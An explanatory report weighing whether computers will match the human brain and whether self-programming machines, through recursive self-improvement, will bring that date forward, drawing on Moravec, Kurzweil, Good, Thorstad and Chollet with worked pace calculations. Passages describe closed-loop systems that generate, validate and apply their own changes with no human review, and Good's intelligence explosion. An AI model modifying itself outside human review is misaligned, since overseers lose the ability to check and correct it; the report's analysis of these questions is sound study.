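# Brain-equivalent computers, and whether self-programming machines will bring them sooner

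## What the two questions ask

A brain-equivalent computer is one that can do everything the human brain does. Some computer scientists and futurists have long forecast that researchers will build one. Many of them add that self-programming machines, which change their own programs or write those of their successors, will make this happen sooner.

The forecast therefore makes two claims, and a person can accept either without the other. In "The Singularity May Never Be Near", the computer scientist Toby Walsh gave six arguments against a technological singularity, meaning a runaway growth in machine intelligence. Yampolskiy (2017) pointed out in his reply, *The Singularity May Be Near*, that Walsh doubted only the runaway growth and did not deny that AI would come to surpass human intelligence. Someone else could consistently expect machines to speed up research a great deal and still hold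 that computers will never have, say, conscious experience. The two claims also depend on different evidence. Whether anyone can build the machine depends on what the brain does and what hardware and software can match, while the pace depends on how people do research and what delays them.

### What counts as "all the functions"

William Sims Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation asked 26 experts when they expected a long list of technologies to arrive. *Survey of NBIC Applications* (Bainbridge, 2005) prints the full list, which includes machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". The median answer for that item was 2085. Strictly, the experts were estimating when the computing power and knowledge to build such machines would exist, which could be years before anyone paid for one. The larger difficulty is that "functionally" has at least three meanings.

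"Brain-equivalent" can mean that a computer does every task a brain can do. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, uses this definition and defines a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. Another is reviewing a paper submitted to the journal *Nature*, within a week, about as well as an average peer reviewer. He excludes tasks that belong to the brain only because it is living tissue.

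It can also mean that the machine reproduces the brain's workings. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes a simulation, which matches only the outward results, from an emulation, which also matches the internal chain of causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. A model trained on one person's diary may imitate that person's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. A true emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

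Sandberg and Bostrom think builders could copy a brain without knowing why it is intelligent, using only a full inventory of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. This requires some level of detail below which finer detail stops mattering. If the brain has no such level, they accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible. That would not, by itself, stop a machine from doing the same tasks in some other way.

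Finally, "all the functions" can include having a mind, with experiences. Sandberg and Bostrom list this as a separate criterion of success from being able to do a human job, and say it is not obvious how their higher criteria relate. In their view, doing the job requires no strong philosophical assumptions, but having experiences requires at least that the same mental state can arise in different physical materials. *Replication Ethics* (2017) adds that even a working emulation of a human brain need not be conscious, since consciousness might depend on what a thing is made of as well as how it is organised.

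People who expect a brain-equivalent computer soon usually mean one that matches the brain's performance. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much computing power it takes to reach human performance, and when he wrote about "functions" in Scientific American, his examples were recognition and navigation. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and leaves open how it works and whether it is conscious. The inventor Ray Kurzweil does discuss how the brain works, but as a way to reproduce its abilities. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he describes mathematical models of several dozen brain regions, whose methods engineers have recreated in conventional software.

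Sceptics about the machine itself more often have workings or experience in mind, though not always consistently. The Cambridge physiologist Dennis Bray (2011), for example, argued that nobody has the tools to replicate the brain's biological hardware or knows how to connect it up, and that without something equivalent to development and learning a computer network of any size would be "just another electric doll". He then said that perhaps this will not matter, because machines may advance without anyone modelling every last detail of the brain. Within a few lines he had moved from workings to performance, which considerably weakens his objection. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner*, Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, answered a question about computers "as capable as the brain" by naming caring, empathy, sharing, ingenuity and innovation. Anyone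 can test a machine for ingenuity, but caring is harder to test because it could mean behaving considerately or feeling something, and a forecast of one is little help in predicting the other.

Performance is the easiest of these standards to check. The interviewer in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014) defined success as filling a human social role so as to set aside consciousness and personal identity. Performance is also the standard that matters for the argument about pace, since a machine that does research well speeds up research whether or not it resembles a brain inside. This report therefore uses "brain-equivalent computer" to mean one that meets the performance standard, unless a sentence specifies workings or experience.

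### What counts as self-programming

The term "self-programming" is used just as loosely. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) review 1,250 recent papers and complain that the field's terms, such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve", lump together very different ambitions. For the forecast, the useful distinction is among adjusting numbers, editing code and doing research.

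Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of internal numbers called weights. A network learns from examples, adjusting its weights a little after each one so that its next answer is likely to be better. A spam filter of this type adjusts its weights when a user marks a message as junk. In a loose sense, it has reprogrammed itself. But people wrote the ordinary code that adjusts the weights, and that code stays the same however long the filter runs.

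A program that edits its own code goes further. For example, a coding assistant that keeps losing its place in long files might write itself a better search tool and use it from then on. It would be rewriting its harness, the ordinary code that surrounds a model and manages its memory, tools and search. Its weights need not change. *SIA* (2026) describes a field split into two largely separate groups, one that lets an AI system rewrite the harness while the weights stay fixed, and another that updates the weights with a hand-written procedure while the harness stays fixed.

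An AI system can also do the research that produces its successor. A company might use its current model to suggest changes to the training method, run trials overnight, and pick the best settings for next year's model. The current model may not change itself at all. Chen and colleagues put this in a separate category because the gains build up from one system to the next rather than within a single system.

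Nearly all current AI systems learn by adjusting their weights, so today's pace of progress already includes whatever that contributes. Editing code and researching a successor are different because they can change how improvements are made. If they do, one improvement can help produce the next. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and people disagree about how strong it is and whether it keeps going or fades.

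The boundaries are less clear than these examples suggest. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces networks that learn to modify their own weights back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a language model writes a small program that directly alters its own weights, and the altered model then writes the next edit. Like the spam filter, this system changes only numbers, but it writes the procedure for changing them instead of following a fixed one, so it belongs with the disputed cases. Code editing and research on AI can also overlap. Researchers who let an agent (a language model that runs in a loop with tools to carry out tasks of many steps) rewrite its own code have typically kept the changes that improve some stand-in measure, such as its skill at software engineering. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*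 (2026) describes a method that instead keeps changes according to how well the new version does AI research.

Who checks the result also matters. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic test does the scoring and people audit the outcome. In the third, a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. A machine can help speed up research under any of these arrangements. The forecast does not depend on removing people from the process, which only the closed loop does.

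### How to count computing

Arguments about both claims use a few measures of computing. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. FLOP measures an amount of computing, like kilometres travelled, while FLOP/s measures a rate, like kilometres per hour.

The numbers are too long to write out, so researchers use powers of ten. The small raised figure gives the number of zeros. 10³ is 1,000, and 10¹⁵ is a one with fifteen zeros, or a million billion. Each step up multiplies the number by ten, which makes 10¹⁷ 10,000 times as much as 10¹³, though the two can look close.

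For scale, Carlsmith gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the V100, a chip that cost around $10,000 in 2020, and about 4 × 10¹⁷ for Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with a budget of about $1 billion. A person doing one sum every second would need roughly three million years to do what the V100 can do in one second. Carlsmith warns that besides enough FLOP/s, a computer needs enough memory and has to move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. It also needs the right software, which may be much harder to get than the hardware.

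"Compute" usually means the amount of calculation available or used. Two of the three kinds AI developers use are training compute, which makes a model, and inference compute, which runs the finished model. Training can take far more compute than a single run. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, a network that classifies images, which needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP for one image but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. At the V100's full speed, which real programs rarely reach, one image would take a ten-thousandth of a second and the training about 28 hours.

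The remaining use, called experimental compute, is testing research ideas, including the many that fail. Suppose a team tries 50 ideas, each in a trial run one tenth the size of the final training run. Together, the trials use five times as much compute as the final run. A self-programming machine that generates ideas very quickly still needs chips to test them.

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. If someone found a way to train an equally accurate ResNet-152 with 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 10¹⁹, algorithmic efficiency would have risen tenfold, and the 28 hours would shrink to under three on the same chips. Because this kind of improvement is a change in software, a self-programming machine could in principle make it without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

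### What it means to speed up

Speeding up the work means getting more of it done in a year than people would at today's pace. If the pace doubles, work that would have taken two years takes one. Pace here means the pace of the whole job, so a machine that writes code ten times as fast as a person does not make research ten times as fast if the researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

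Suppose a brain-equivalent computer is 20 years of work away at today's pace, and self-programming machines will double that pace but never increase it again. Suppose the doubling comes after year 4. At that point researchers have 16 years' worth of work left, which takes them 8 years at the doubled pace, so they finish in year 12.

If the pace instead doubles every 4 years, the first 4 years again yield 4 years' worth of work. The next 4 years, at double the pace, yield another 8, for a total of 12. The remaining 8 years' worth takes 2 years at four times today's pace, so the work ends in year 10.

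So a single doubling saves eight years, and the further doubling saves only two more. A tool that makes human researchers twice as productive, and then never improves, would be enough to bring the date forward. This requires neither runaway growth nor a machine that meets the definition in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), one that can "improve itself better than its human creators can improve it". In self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress keeps speeding up even though human labour and computing hardware have stopped growing. Even a pace that doubles every 4 years need not meet that definition, because the doublings might come from hiring more people and buying more chips.

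If the goal is further off, it matters much more whether the gains continue. The table shows the same calculation for a job that turns out to be twice as long.

| Pace of work | 20 years of work ends in | 40 years of work ends in |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at today's level | year 20 | year 40 |
| Doubles once, after year 4 | year 12 | year 22 |
| Doubles every 4 years | year 10 | halfway through year 14 |

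Repeated doubling beats a single doubling by eight and a half years when there are 40 years of work to do, compared with two years when there are 20. The table also shows how a forecaster can be right about the speed-up but wrong about the date. Someone who expects 20 years of work and a single doubling will predict year 12. If there are actually 40 years of work, the computer will arrive ten years later than predicted, even if the doubling happens exactly as expected.

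## The case for an early brain-equivalent computer

People who expect a brain-equivalent computer soon usually argue from hardware or from self-programming. The hardware argument is that computers keep getting faster for the money and that AI improves along with them. The self-programming argument is that once machines can work on their own design, people will no longer have to do all of it themselves.

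### Faster machines

Moravec argued in 1998 that AI improves at about the same pace as the computers AI researchers use. He measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where one instruction is a basic step such as adding two numbers. At 1 MIPS, a robot's vision program could track a white line. At 10 MIPS it could follow a complicated patch of grey, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road.

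Moravec had to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long while computers improved enormously. He argued that AI researchers did not have the improved computers. From 1960 to 1990 general computer power grew about a hundred-thousand-fold, yet AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS, because the field had moved from a few of the largest machines in the world to many cheap ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. Chess is a rough check on this account. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines even while other AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS, and chess programs kept improving until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

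In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected that many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because they thought computing power was the limit there. They chose problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and a faster machine might do little for those. This is a fair complaint about Moravec's choice of examples. Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing and knowledge. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received gigantic computers, but in the circumstances of the time he still considered computer power "the pacing factor for AI".

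Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats the hardware trend as one case of a much wider pattern. He claims that technological progress speeds up because people use the best results of one stage to produce the next. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous ones. As a technology becomes better value, it also attracts more money, which speeds up its progress again. Each method eventually reaches its limit, and engineers switch to another. Progress with each method follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat, and Kurzweil argues that these curves join into one long exponential curve.

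Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. This price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. The machines used five successive methods, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. A common objection is that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, must end. Kurzweil agreed that it would, by 2019 at the latest, but replied that the trend in price-performance had already continued through four changes of method.

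He found similar curves in computer memory, communications and DNA sequencing. When scientists began reading the human genome, critics calculated that the job would take thousands of years at the speed of existing methods. The scientists finished slightly ahead of their fifteen-year schedule.

Kurzweil also gives a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Putting these together gives

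dW/dt = kW, so W(t) = W(0)e^(kt),

where k is a constant. That is ordinary exponential growth, with the same doubling time for ever. He then adds spending on computing, N, which grows exponentially too. If N rises at a rate g, the equation becomes dW/dt = ke^(gt)W, and the growth rate itself now grows exponentially. Suppose computing power doubles every two years today and spending doubles every ten. Ten years from now, computing power will be doubling every year. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. The formula he prints as the solution actually grows more slowly than that, but his equations do support the claim.

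The model's weak point is its assumptions. It has no term for the people who do the research, so new knowledge comes from computing alone, and the thousandth improvement takes no more computing than the first. Someone who doubts that machines do much of the research, or who thinks improvements get harder to find, has no reason to accept the curve as a forecast, however well it fits the past.

### Finding the software

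Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that a fast computer with the wrong program is useless. Kurzweil called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and, in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), said the software mattered more. Some of their colleagues went further. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his own adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought computers were already powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, cheaper chips would not bring the date forward much, because theoretical breakthroughs can't be produced on demand.

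Those who argue from hardware reply that cheap computing also lowers the cost of searching for software. In 1974 Moravec suggested linking a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, and he expected the growing machine to be "a platform to evolve the algorithms". Later evidence came from programs that read printed text. At the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers ran at about 10 MIPS, these programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Moravec noted that once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn an unusual typeface from examples, and that the best programs of 1998 learned everything that way. Faster hardware was now doing work that programmers used to do. A company could also train a program once, over several months, and then give every customer a copy.

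Moravec had a more general reason to think that trial and error would be enough. Evolution produced natural intelligence in no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, counting all the failures, and he thought engineers had already retraced much of its route. But each experiment was the whole life of an animal in a real environment, which engineers might find expensive to imitate. So Hanson asked how many trials AI would need and how much each would cost, and Moravec had no figures to give.

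Kurzweil's preferred method is to copy the brain. In his account, researchers would cut a frozen brain into very thin slices, record its neurons and connections, and work out the methods that each region uses. He expects scanning to improve with computer hardware, because better scanning depends largely on more computing. He also thinks researchers need not see every connection, because each region contains considerable redundancy. A good enough copy of the whole brain would include even abilities that nobody has thought to describe, which a programmer working by trial and error might overlook.

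Moravec's exchange with Hanson shows where self-programming machines might fit in. Moravec imagined 1,000 AI researchers who each cost $100,000 a year and use a computer that costs the same. The computers start at 100 MIPS, full human performance takes 100 million MIPS, and computing power per dollar doubles every year. The researchers need a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings, so they succeed in year 20. He then considered keeping only ten of them and giving each a $10 million machine. Those machines would be fast enough by year 14. But many discoveries depend on luck, he wrote, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", so he did not believe that ten people could try enough ideas by then.

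So in his own model, progress needs many attempts as well as fast computers. Hanson drew from this the odd conclusion that, if adding workers never made research less efficient, the best plan would be to stop work immediately and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Nobody could find and train that many people in a day, but if a program could do AI research, its owner could run as many copies as the available computers allowed.

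### Machines that work on themselves

The statistician I. J. Good discussed such machines in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He said that an organisation learns if it changes its procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method it uses to make those changes is also a procedure, which it can learn to improve. For example, a chess player gets better at endgames by practising them. If she notices that she remembers more when she practises before breakfast, and starts doing so regularly, she also improves the way she learns. Good saw that a machine would need some way to recognise an improvement, and suggested that it might reward itself for finding simpler ways to classify its experiences. He admitted that a general measure of this was not easy to provide.

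*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes a route to machines that design machines. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. Good concluded that most of the difficulty lay in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times as much as the lizard machine, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than an ordinary baby. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected science to advance explosively at that stage.

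*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

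In 1962 B. V. Bowden objected on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to produce a human brain by having a child. Good agreed that a machine with ordinary abilities would be poor value, but thought that one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent.

Good's explosion cannot make a brain-equivalent computer arrive sooner, because the machine that starts it, by definition, already surpasses everyone at everything intellectual. The explosion could speed up later advances, but little of the work towards brain equivalence would remain by then. The 1962 version starts slightly earlier, with a machine that can learn whatever the young Newton could, but that machine is already close to brain-equivalent. Other writers describe the same order. Kurzweil places the milestone of machines creating their own next generation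 after people have created intelligent machines. In Scientific American, Moravec's robot scientists come from the generation of robots that already has a humanlike amount of computing power.

A self-programming machine can bring the date forward only if it becomes good at programming, or at AI research more broadly, while it still lacks other abilities that a brain has. For example, it might find a better training method overnight but be unable to fold a shirt or notice that a colleague is upset.

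There is some reason to expect machines to develop in this uneven way. Minsky (1982) observed in *Why People Think Computers Can't* that programs had mastered expert skills before childish ones. In 1961 James Slagle wrote a program that solved calculus problems well enough to get an A on an MIT exam. Researchers didn't build a robot that could see and move well enough to stack children's blocks until around 1970. Minsky's explanation was that an expert may need to know surprisingly little, even if that knowledge was hard to discover. Slagle's program used about a hundred facts, while a child building a toy house has to combine knowledge of shape, balance, space, time and much else.

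Programming looks more like calculus than like playing with blocks, so this pattern favours the forecast. Minsky was more cautious. He saw "no special problem" in giving machines the insight to change and improve themselves, but only once they had enough common sense to understand how programs work, which in 1982 he thought was a long way off. If machines need most of a person's common sense before they can improve programs, self-programming will come too late to help much.

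Minsky nevertheless gave two reasons to take the idea seriously. First, a child who works out a better way to learn can use it to find still better ways, and he thought this improvement could grow exponentially. Second, self-programming may be unavoidable. A machine that has to solve new kinds of problems may need to understand how it solves easier ones, and a machine that understands itself that well could also change itself. In a 1966 essay on artificial intelligence, he had already predicted that programs would evolve rapidly once people had devised some that could truly improve themselves.

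In *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 1985, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff listed a machine that could usefully work on improving itself as an earlier milestone than one with roughly human problem-solving ability, which is the order on which the forecast depends. He also considered what would happen if machines did the research that makes computing cheaper. For example, if the first doubling of computing power took four years, and each doubling let the machines complete the next one in half the time, the doublings would take 4 years, 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, and the total would never exceed 8 years. Solomonoff called the point at which the equations give an infinite result the "infinity point". He did not take it literally, since an infinite answer usually means that the equations have stopped applying.

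Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, later used the name "seed AI" for a system designed from the start to understand, modify and improve itself. The name reflects the idea that the first version can be much less capable than the system it grows into. Yudkowsky thought such a system might have an unusual aptitude for this work. People see shapes without effort because much of the brain is devoted to vision, but nobody is born with an equivalent sense for code. He thought designers could try to give a machine one.

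More recent authors start from systems that already write code. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argued that if AI systems could do all the work of AI research, better software alone might be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Favaro and Clark of the AI developer Anthropic made a related case from current trends. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". People who work for an AI company can see evidence that outsiders cannot, but they also have an interest in how people judge its products.

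### The argument in six premises

No single author states the whole argument, but their claims fit together as follows.

1. Computers can perform all the functions of the brain.
2. Computers will have enough computing power to do so.
3. Machines can reprogram themselves, or program their successors, before they have all of those functions.
4. This makes AI research faster.
5. The gains do not run out.
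6. The gains reach every function of the brain.

Moravec makes the clearest case for premise 1. In Scientific American he divides it into two claims: that the brain's structure and behaviour arise entirely from physical law, and that a computer can simulate physical law. He adds that if the premise is false, some human or animal skill will remain beyond robots even when they have enough computing power to match a whole brain. Such a gap would be evidence against the premise but not conclusive, because it could also mean that nobody has yet found the right program.

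Moravec based premise 2 on an estimate scaled up from the retina. The premise also depends partly on software, since a more efficient program needs less computing power. Good wrote that the brain might perform far more operations than a machine would need. Neurons are unreliable, and some of their work may be duplication that a computer made of reliable parts could omit.

The early authors could support premise 4 with experience as well as theory. In 1962 Good reported that people could modify programs in minutes rather than weeks, and he expected this to speed up work on AI. Three years later he predicted that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual work would come from people and machines working closely together. The machine would do routine work quickly and accurately, and the person would supply the imagination. Such help from machines could bring the first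 brain-equivalent computer sooner, and it does not depend on Good's intelligence explosion.

Good needs premise 5 for the explosion. He thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence has no ceiling near the human level. One of his reasons was that biology may have stopped the brain from growing, for example because a larger head might make a person top-heavy. Computers don't have that problem. But an editor's note at the end of the same essay says some scientific problems might be so hard that even an excellent artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them.

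Authors on the hardware side don't need many of the premises. Moravec needs premises 1 and 2, and the assumption that people with fast computers will find the right programs. Kurzweil needs the same two premises, plus a form of 4 and 5 in which computers help people design better computers. Ordinary design software can do this without rewriting itself. Solomonoff, Yudkowsky and the Anthropic authors depend on premises 3 and 4. Eth and Davidson need those and premise 5, but not premise 6, because software for AI research could keep improving even if robots remained clumsy.

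The table shows what happens to each half of the forecast when one premise fails and the others hold.

| Premise that fails | Can researchers still build the computer? | Can self-programming still bring it sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computers can perform the functions | No | No |
| 2. There is enough computing power | No | No |
| 3. Self-programming comes early | Yes | No |
| 4. It makes research faster | Yes | No |
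| 5. The gains do not run out | Yes | Yes, but by a limited amount |
| 6. The gains reach every function | Yes | Only if the functions left out are not the slowest to build |

The first half therefore still holds even if any or all of premises 3 to 6 are false, as long as people keep working on the problem and can solve it themselves. The second half does not need premise 5, since doubling the pace of research even once saves years.

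These authors discuss premise 6 much less than the others, although the date may depend on it. Suppose self-programming machines let researchers finish every function in 5 years instead of 20, except handling unfamiliar objects as deftly as a person. If learning this takes 20 years of practice with real robots, and better software does not shorten it, the brain-equivalent computer still arrives in year 20. Kurzweil's plan to copy the whole brain would avoid this problem if it worked. Otherwise, the forecast holds only if self-programming machines speed up the development of the skills of Minsky's child with the blocks as well as those of the calculus student.

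## The case that self-programming will speed progress only a little

Someone can accept that computers will one day match the brain, and that machines will learn to program themselves before then, but still expect self-programming to save little time. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar split among people who watch researchers use AI to speed up AI research. Some see the early stages of the feedback loop that Good described, while others see something more like the ordinary use of tools. The second group usually doubts premise 4 of the argument above, that self-programming makes research much faster, or premise 5, that the gains do not run out.

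### No speed-up, one speed-up or a fading one

A sceptic might mean that self-programming will not speed up the work at all, that it will speed it up once, or that the speed-up will fade. People often confuse these claims, partly because they use "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) found that some writers use the term whenever a model's abilities help to make better models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for growth that needs no people. Two writers can therefore agree about the facts but disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is happening.

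In the earlier table, a computer that is 20 years of work away arrives in year 20 if the pace of work stays the same, and in year 12 if the pace doubles once, after year 4.

Fading could mean that each gain is smaller than the last. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh points out that if each generation of a system improves by only half as much as the one before, the system can improve for ever without getting beyond double its original intelligence. Suppose the pace of research behaves like this, with a new generation every year from the end of year 4. The pace rises to 1.5 times today's, then 1.75, then 1.875, without ever reaching 2. The computer still arrives halfway through year 13, only six months later than if the pace had doubled at once. Fading could also mean that the speed-up disappears. If the pace doubles for four years and then drops back to today's level, the computer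 arrives in year 16.

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI models are becoming central to their own development, but predicts that friction will keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve. He still thinks AI could become good enough to replace most remote workers.

### Thorstad on growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving machines will improve at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than people. Some writers he cites mean 100 to 1,000 times more intelligent. He starts from the premise that such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim needs strong evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years, whereas in a model by Bostrom it takes just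 under 18 months.

Thorstad's next premise is that rapid growth usually slows down. For example, world population had been growing faster and faster, and a well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. His last premise is that defenders of the hypothesis have not shown why AI should be different.

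Bostrom did offer a reason. In his model,

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is quality-adjusted design effort, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further unit of improvement. Once a machine does the designing, optimisation power grows with the machine's intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes the rate of improvement proportional to I². He defended this assumption by supposing that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and improvements in software. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since economists estimate that the research needed to double hardware capacity grew 18-fold.

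Thorstad's own argument relies mainly on the claim that discoveries get harder as research goes on. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The fish near the surface are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. He argues that better researchers do not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the researcher.

The growing difficulty of discoveries is a good argument against a long intelligence explosion, but it matters much less for when the first brain-equivalent computer arrives. Thorstad writes that harder discoveries may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A careful forecaster who says that people need another 20 years should already have allowed for that difficulty. A machine that doubles the rate of discovery would still halve the time needed, even when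 the remaining discoveries are hard. Moore's law held for decades because companies kept adding researchers and money, and machines that can do research would be another way to add researchers.

Even if a singularity is ruled out, progress could still be very fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives two conditions for growth to infinity in a finite time: the improvements must add up without limit, and the gaps between them must shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite time. Solomonoff's example meets the second condition because each gap is half as long as the one before. If every generation takes a year, no singularity can occur, however large each improvement is.

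Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The survey measured chess and Go by Elo rating, a scale on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, counting a draw as half a win. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. This objection does not cover the other three fields, but it shows that the argument depends heavily on the choice of scale.

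### The slowest step

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is a more direct objection to the forecast, because a bottleneck can limit even the first doubling of pace. He notes that if nine tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

Suppose one cycle of AI research takes 100 days. Researchers spend 40 of them programming, 25 deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and 35 waiting for experiments to finish. If programming becomes 10 times faster, it takes 4 days and the cycle takes 64. The cycle now takes 64% of its former time, which is a speed-up of 100/64, or 1.56. If programming becomes instant, the cycle still takes 60 days, and the speed-up is 1.67. In general, when a share p of the work becomes s times faster,

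speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

With p = 0.4, no value of s can raise the speed-up above 1/0.6, or 1.67.

| What changes | Programming | Deciding and interpreting | Experiments | Whole cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 days | 25 days | 35 days | 100 days | 1 |
| Programming 10 times faster | 4 | 25 | 35 | 64 | 1.56 |
| Programming instant | 0 | 25 | 35 | 60 | 1.67 |
| Everything but experiments 10 times faster | 4 | 2.5 | 35 | 41.5 | 2.41 |
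| Everything 10 times faster | 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 10 | 10 |

If the pace of progress rises to 1.56 times today's after year 4, the computer due at the end of year 20 arrives about three months into year 15, nearly six years early. Whether that counts as "only a little" is a matter of judgement.

But machines may take over the work of the other 60 days as well. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark thought that within a year or two a model might train its own successor from start to finish. He expected this to happen first as a demonstration with a less advanced model, because the most advanced ones cost far more and depend on the hard work of many people.

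The reply works only if machines can choose experiments and interpret results about as well as people do. Otherwise, bad experiments would use up the time they saved on thinking. The machines would also have to work without waiting days for someone to approve each step.

Lambert doubts they will manage it soon. He finds AI systems useful for improving a single score, such as how well a model predicts a set of test texts, but says the best researchers make many ideas work together. He also doubts adding more agents will help for long. A researcher who directs three or four of them gains a great deal, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. A machine could direct them instead, but Lambert expects it to have the same problem, partly because similar models tend to propose similar solutions.

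As the table shows, making everything else ten times faster gives a speed-up of only 2.41 if researchers still wait 35 days for experiments. More chips would shorten the wait, but a self-programming machine cannot make chips by writing software. Eth and Davidson of Forethought suggest that better software could shorten it instead. If a better algorithm lets researchers train the same test model with a tenth of the compute, the wait falls to 3.5 days, and the last row of the table becomes possible. But researchers might use the saved compute to test larger models, and then they would wait as long as before. The reply therefore also depends on small experiments, which use little compute, being a good guide to what works in large models.

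### Chollet on surroundings and culture

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, agrees that self-improvement is real, saying in the AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential* that "you can absolutely accelerate any problem-solving process". He doesn't expect an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. The table shows a simple case in which, once programming is instant, further improvements to it add nothing.

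Chollet set out a broader argument in his 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". Florent Crivello quotes its main premises in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. A brain is one piece of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation. At present, environment, rather than brainpower, limits what people achieve. A gifted mathematician born 20,000 years ago, for example, would have had no books, no colleagues and no notation. If this is right, a better brain in the same surroundings will not achieve much more.

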